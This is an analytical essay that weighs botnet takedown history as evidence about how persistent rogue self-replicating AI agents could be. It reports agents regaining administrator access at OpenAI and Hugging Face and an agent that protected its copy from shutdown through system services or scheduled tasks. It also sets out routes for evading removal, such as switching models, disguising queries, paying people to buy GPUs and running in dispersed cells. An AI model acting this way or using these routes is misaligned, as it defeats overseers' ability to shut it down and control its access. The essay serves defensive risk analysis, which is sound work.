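In the OpenAI incident, agents seem to have regained a kind of access that OpenAI had taken away, but this looks more like reseeding by a human operator than a recovery by the agents. According to OpenAI, an agent first gained administrator access to an internal software service on 26 June. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI took the service offline and revoked credentials on 4 July, then resumed its tests on 7 July. METR found that agents had administrator access again by about 13 July. OpenAI had started the new runs itself,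 and the agents in them may have known nothing about the earlier ones.

It is less clear what happened after Hugging Face shut the agents out. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company removed their foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the route they had used to get in. METR dates the last meaningful attack to 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. METR's investigation did not cover anything after that day, so it cannot show whether any agent regained access.

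An experiment on recovery would let an AI worm spread through a network, then have defenders remove some of its copies and keep responding as it tried to return. It would have to measure:

- how long the worm takes to regain its earlier size after losing, say, half or nine-tenths of its copies
- how many machines it retakes after defenders have fixed the original weakness, since this requires a new method
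- how well it recovers when defenders target its GPU machines instead of removing copies at random
- whether it recovers faster or slower in later rounds, as both sides learn
- how much help it gets from people, including anyone who restarts it

Researchers would also need to run an ordinary worm in the same network, because Mozi shows that a botnet can grow back without intelligence. If the AI worm recovered no better than the ordinary one, its ability to adapt would not explain its recovery. Comparing the AI worm with malware controlled by a skilled person would show how much of the operator's work the agent had taken over.

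## What the botnet record implies about rogue AI

Some people who worry about rogue AI cite Emotet's return as a warning. The argument behind the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Worms fail when their fixed method of spreading fails.
2. Botnets came back after takedowns because intelligent operators changed the method.
3. A capable AI agent could carry that ability in every copy of itself.
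4. So a rogue AI agent would be at least as hard to remove as a botnet.

### Testing the premises

Worms can keep spreading after their method fails. Conficker and Mozi both kept infecting machines for years with nobody controlling or using them. In *AI Replication*, the security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) also gives reasons for the decline of internet-wide worms that have little to do with adaptability. Attackers began saving their best vulnerabilities for spying and sabotage, and came to prefer quieter methods. Software makers added protections, companies installed patches sooner, and the machines on the internet became less alike.

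The second premise fits Emotet, whose operators changed its encryption, and Kimwolf, whose operators moved its control address to Ethereum. It fits Kelihos less well, since Levashov rebuilt that botnet three times without fixing the weakness that defenders kept exploiting. He didn't have to fix it because he could buy new infections. Qakbot's developers changed their code, but their botnet stayed small. Operators needed a supply of new machines to infect at least as much as a new method.

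The best evidence for the third premise is the worm built by Guan and colleagues, whose copies could each choose their own attacks. In two runs, the agent also protected a new copy from being shut down, which nobody had asked it to do. In one run it registered the copy as a system service that would restart automatically, and in the other it scheduled a task that kept relaunching the copy. Emotet restarted itself in a similar way, but only because its developers had programmed it to.

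However, copies that share a model probably share its blind spots, so a trap that catches one may catch many. Rebuilding a botnet also took some operators months of work. According to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), AI could automate cyber campaigns of that length within years if progress continues, which implies that it can't yet.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the agent also had the operators' other advantages, such as savings, partners and bots that run on almost any device. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a more useful test. It says an agent's persistence becomes practical when it creates copies faster than defenders remove them:

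$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

This is the condition λ > μ from the reseeding model. Intelligence may help an agent meet it but isn't required. Mozi meets it whenever defenders clean some of its devices, while an intelligent agent that needs rare hardware might not.

### Agents made of text files

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes agents that could spread without copying a language model. Its main example is OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. To copy itself, an agent would rent a server, download OpenClaw, upload those files and start the program. The copy would send its queries to an AI company's model, as the original did.

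The author mentions Emotet in a footnote, as an example of how costly malware can be and how soon it can return after a large police operation. The post describes four main ways to stop such agents, and most of them have a weakness that botnet operators would recognize:

- Hosting companies can shut down the server, but the agent might move to a host that is harder to find or to a network with no central owner.
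- AI companies can refuse to answer its queries, but it might disguise them or switch to another model.
- Financial companies can cut off its money, although this is harder with cryptocurrency.
- Defenders can exploit flaws in the agent's software, until its developers fix them.

The author also expects agents to evolve, because they can edit their own files and the versions that spread best will become more common. One reader compared a half-finished cleanup to stopping a course of antibiotics early, since the surviving agents will be the hardest to remove. The botnet record gives this only limited support. Kelihos did gain more encryption after its takeovers, but a person added it, and the next takeover still worked.

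The post's author thinks these agents would cause harm much as computer viruses do, through scams, spam and stolen computing power, and are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. In a later comment, the author put the chance of serious harm during 2026 at under 20 per cent, partly because only a few companies offered models good enough to run such an agent, and those companies could intervene.

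### The debate over autonomous replication

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* is much more pessimistic. Its author imagines an agent that rents a GPU for a dollar an hour. If the agent reliably earns that much, it can keep running, and if it earns slightly more, it can pay for copies. The author expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but by then the agent may resemble an "endemic virus". Restarting every cloud provider's machines would not remove it, because people could download the model again and some copies could lie dormant on private computers.

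If AI becomes able to copy itself, hide and resist shutdown, the author gives a 60 per cent chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control. This estimate depends on the claim that, through natural selection, agents that avoid deletion will survive and their goals will gradually shift toward taking over. Botnets offer no evidence for this claim, because people chose what the botnets would be used for.

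The main critic in the replies to the post thought rogue agents would have to live at the edges of society while people hunted them. To remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would attract police attention. The critic worried more about the millions of other AI systems that people would meanwhile be giving access to sensitive work. The critic compared rogue agents to North Korea's weapons program during an arms race between the United States and China, a real but smaller problem that the main rivals could deal with if they cooperated.

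Another participant argued more narrowly that it might be hard to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability. Such agents could work in dozens or hundreds of separate cells and pay people to buy GPUs in shops. The participant noted that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks, even with large resources, but did not expect the agents to control even 5 per cent of the world's GPUs or think these skills alone would let them take over.

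The two sides disagree less about persistence than they seem to. In the model used for Mozi, the population settles at a size that depends on $K$, the number of machines it could infect. For an AI agent, $K$ would be the number of suitable GPU machines that it can break into or afford. If $K$ is 10,000 and each copy makes 0.10 new ones a day when most machines are free, the population settles at 5,000 when defenders remove 5 per cent of copies a day, and at 1,000 when they remove 9 per cent. Above 10 per cent, it dies out. An agent could therefore be endemic, as the post warns, and still be small, as its critics expect. The post's more serious predictions depend on $K$ continuing to grow, or on a small population becoming much more capable.

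### The reassuring view

The botnet record can also be reassuring. For two decades, skilled criminals have controlled networks of up to millions of computers and worked hard to keep them. They have disrupted hospitals and towns and extorted large sums, but the damage has stayed within limits that governments and insurers could handle. Emotet was well below its old size four months after it returned, and Qakbot almost certainly never got back to its old size.

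Defenders have also learned. The Conficker Working Group succeeded after FireEye had failed against Srizbi, and defenders eventually sinkholed even Sality. But Sality had already lost nearly all its machines by then, so some of the decline in botnets has other causes.

Rohlf, writing from a security engineer's point of view, accepts that an agent might have reasons to copy itself, such as surviving a hardware failure. But he argues that it would need GPUs, storage and money, which it would have to earn or steal. It would also have trouble attacking computers it can't examine from the inside. Human attackers have the same problem, which is one reason they so often send phishing emails instead.

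Part of Rohlf's argument is now out of date. He wrote in October 2024 that no existing model could break into systems in real time, and that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. By 2026, Guan and colleagues and Palisade Research had shown agents breaking into laboratory machines and starting working copies, and OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. The researchers had planted weaknesses in the laboratory machines, so Rohlf may still be right that well-defended targets are hard to study from outside.

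He also thought that securing AI agents was fairly straightforward apart from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. He had said that agents are safe to run only when their isolation is set up correctly. OpenAI's controls failed to keep its agents off the internet, which is consistent with that principle but suggests that even a leading AI company finds it hard to apply. His point about the cost of hardware has held up better, since researchers still see getting suitable GPUs as a main obstacle.

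### Intelligence or safe havens

Botnets may have survived mainly because their operators lived in places where police couldn't arrest them. Levashov and the operators of Mariposa both responded quickly to takedowns, but Levashov, who had a safe haven, lasted much longer. Criminal markets also helped by letting Levashov buy infections and giving Emotet's operators a reason to return. If so, an AI agent as intelligent as these operators but without a safe haven or partners would do much worse.

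An AI agent might find havens of its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once agents are running across many organizations' systems, nobody may have the authority to shut them all down. A participant in the replication debate said they knew of no laws against an autonomous AI that otherwise behaves legally. An agent with money could also buy stolen access from the sellers criminals use, if it could first convince them that it wasn't the police.

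Botnet operators probably needed intelligence to change their methods, and safe havens to give them time to do so after each failure. A hosting provider that ignored complaints could give an AI agent that time, but only if it owned the right hardware. Few places that protected botnet operators also had GPUs to spare, and an agent running mainly in a known data center is easier to reach than an operator in Moscow.

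### What limited the harm

Botnets did limited harm partly because their operators held back, a factor the reassuring view leaves out when it credits defenders. Emotet's operators could have tried to wipe more than a million computers at once, but they sold access instead, because a wiped computer would have earned them nothing. Conficker's author hardly used one of the largest botnets ever built. An AI agent with different goals might not hold back.

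Governments don't need ransom payments, so their hackers' record partly tests whether large-scale harm is difficult as well as unprofitable. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, and attributes this to features of the operations themselves. That supports the idea that such harm is difficult. He expects AI to change those features, though not all equally. State hackers also have reasons for restraint, presumably including fear of retaliation, so their record can't show what an attacker without such reasons would achieve.

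An agent that has to pay for its hardware would share some of the criminals' interests. It would lose income if it destroyed the systems its victims use to pay, and it would lose copies if it damaged the machines that run them. This restraint would weaken if the agent no longer needed people, but no botnet operator has been in that position. The botnet record is therefore fairly good evidence about agents that support themselves through fraud and much weaker evidence about agents with destructive aims.

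### Nobody to arrest, but more to seize

The clearest success against a botnet came when police arrested Levashov, but an AI agent can't be arrested. Rohlf concedes that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". If the agent uses an open-weight model, arresting whoever launched it may not help much, since anyone with the files could start it again. In the reseeding model, ν would then never reliably fall to zero.

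An AI agent needs hardware that ordinary malware doesn't. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) tested hacking agents that run on small language models, which need less powerful machines. The agents did poorly even against a practice system designed to be broken into. According to the paper, the model could instead run on the attacker's own computers and receive information from the victim's. But this would bring back a central server that police could seize.

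The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* need no GPUs while they use a company's model, but they would need GPUs if the company cut off their access.

The harder it is for an agent to rent computers, the more defenders can exploit this need for hardware. The critic in the replication debate thought that crime was hard to stop but that payments for computing power were relatively easy to block. Other participants disagreed, and one said they had just rented 24 high-end GPUs without an identity check. Such checks would be easier to introduce than an extradition treaty with Russia, but they would have to cover many small providers in many countries.

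An agent could also get people to help it. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions one entrepreneur who wants to release self-copying agents. Helpers would make the agent harder to remove but would also give police someone to arrest. For now, scarce hardware probably matters more than the lack of an operator, because the best models run on equipment that companies own and can switch off. If cheap, capable models ran on home computers, the lack of an operator would matter more.

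### Whether AI helps defenders more

Rohlf expects AI to help defenders a great deal and attackers only a little. He argues that attackers already have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. Defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

The botnet record shows that finding a flaw doesn't protect computers until they are patched. Many computers still lacked the patch against Conficker months after Microsoft released it. Mozi survives on old devices that may never get a patch. AI can also make attackers faster, since the worm built by Guan and colleagues could exploit newly published flaws.

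Defenders also have to notice the attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites Hugging Face's report that the agents' command-and-control kept moving between public services and short-lived test environments, so defenders could see only part of the activity from any one machine. According to the paper, nobody has measured how reliably defenders can detect this behavior, and most of the evidence comes from a preliminary account of one incident.

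AI will probably help organizations that can install fixes quickly, including the operators of the large data centers that hold most of the best GPUs. It will do less for owners of neglected routers and TV boxes. Those devices can't run a capable model, but an agent could still use them to hide its traffic, as Volt Typhoon did.

### RAND's options for a global emergency

If ordinary removal failed, defenders would need measures that work worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) evaluates three such measures. He assumes an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He considers only options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

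The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its mainland with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would shield many computers, and data centers might be among the better protected. The pulse could also cripple the power grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

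A second option is to shut down the internet. The domain name system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States. Even if all 13 stopped, other servers would keep answering from stored copies for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses instead of domain names, as the simplest malware does. Disrupting the routes between networks would require control of many foreign companies, and physically disconnecting everything is impossible in the time available. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, much as a sinkhole leaves malware on the infected machines.

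Defenders could also release AI programs of their own. One kind would copy itself widely and use up computing power before the rogue AI could. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. The hunter could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But people would have to restrict the hunter to keep control of it, and those restrictions might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

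Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Countries should plan together before a crisis, so that coordinated local and national responses could replace a desperate action by one government. Prevention is extremely important because there may be no good remedy. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights from theft, a preventive step that bears directly on self-copying.

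These conclusions apply to the worst case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center or isolating part of a network, which are closer to what police do against botnets. His paper is therefore little help in judging whether defenders could remove a less capable agent that had reached a few hundred servers.

### Persistence and the chance of catastrophe

The return of most botnets is evidence about how persistent rogue AI might be, but it doesn't show that rogue AI will probably cause a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates rogue AI incidents separately by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to stop). Mozi, for example, is very persistent but currently does little harm. A fast attack could be disastrous even if defenders removed it the next day.

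For a catastrophe that takes long enough for defenders to respond, the probability has three parts:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{escape}) \times P(\text{survival} \mid \text{escape}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{survival})$$

Botnets provide some evidence about how likely an escaped AI agent is to survive attempts to remove it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and a 50 per cent chance of then surviving. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.05 per cent if one surviving agent in 100 causes one, and 0.0005 per cent if one in 10,000 does. Learning that every botnet returns might raise the chance of survival from 50 to 100 per cent, which would only double the overall probability. The chance that a surviving agent causes a catastrophe makes a hundredfold difference in this example, and botnets provide very little evidence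 about it.

The absence of catastrophes from past botnets doesn't show that rogue AI won't cause one. If none of 30 botnets caused a catastrophe, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent per botnet, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. We have much better reasons than this count to think the rate for botnets is far lower, including what their operators wanted and what their software could do, but those reasons may not apply to an AI agent.

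### Worms, botnets or criminal groups

The estimate of persistence itself depends on what one compares AI agents with. On a simple count of infections, Conficker and Mozi both survived, though not as something their owners could use. With botnets and criminal groups, the same events can also give different answers:

| Takedown or arrests | Did the botnet return on a large scale? | Did its people or code carry on? |
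|---|---|---|
| Dyre, 2015 | No | Yes, apparently in TrickBot |
| Kelihos, 2017 | No | No known sign |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Emotet, 2021 | Yes, though smaller at first | Yes |
| Qakbot, 2023 | No | Yes, if the American charges are true |

Two of the five botnets returned, but the people or the code carried on in four of the five, so the fraction doubles depending on which we count. Levashov also rebuilt Kelihos after three earlier takeovers, and including those brings the count of returns to five out of eight. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so none of these fractions shows how often botnets return in general.

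The best comparison depends on the kind of agent. A program that carries a small model and spreads by breaking into machines is closest to a worm, except that it can try new attacks. A large population of agents that divide up work, earn money and replace lost members would be more like a criminal group. Criminal groups have proved harder to get rid of than their botnets, but they suffer from leaks, quarrels and the arrest of members who travel abroad. Copies of one model might avoid some of these problems.

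Websites that sell DDoS attacks may be a better comparison than any botnet for agents made of text files. Both can move to a new server in hours because they have little to move, and both depend on services that other people run. About half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, but they lost most of their visitors. An agent's copies don't need visitors, so the equivalent for them would be losing access to money or to a good model.
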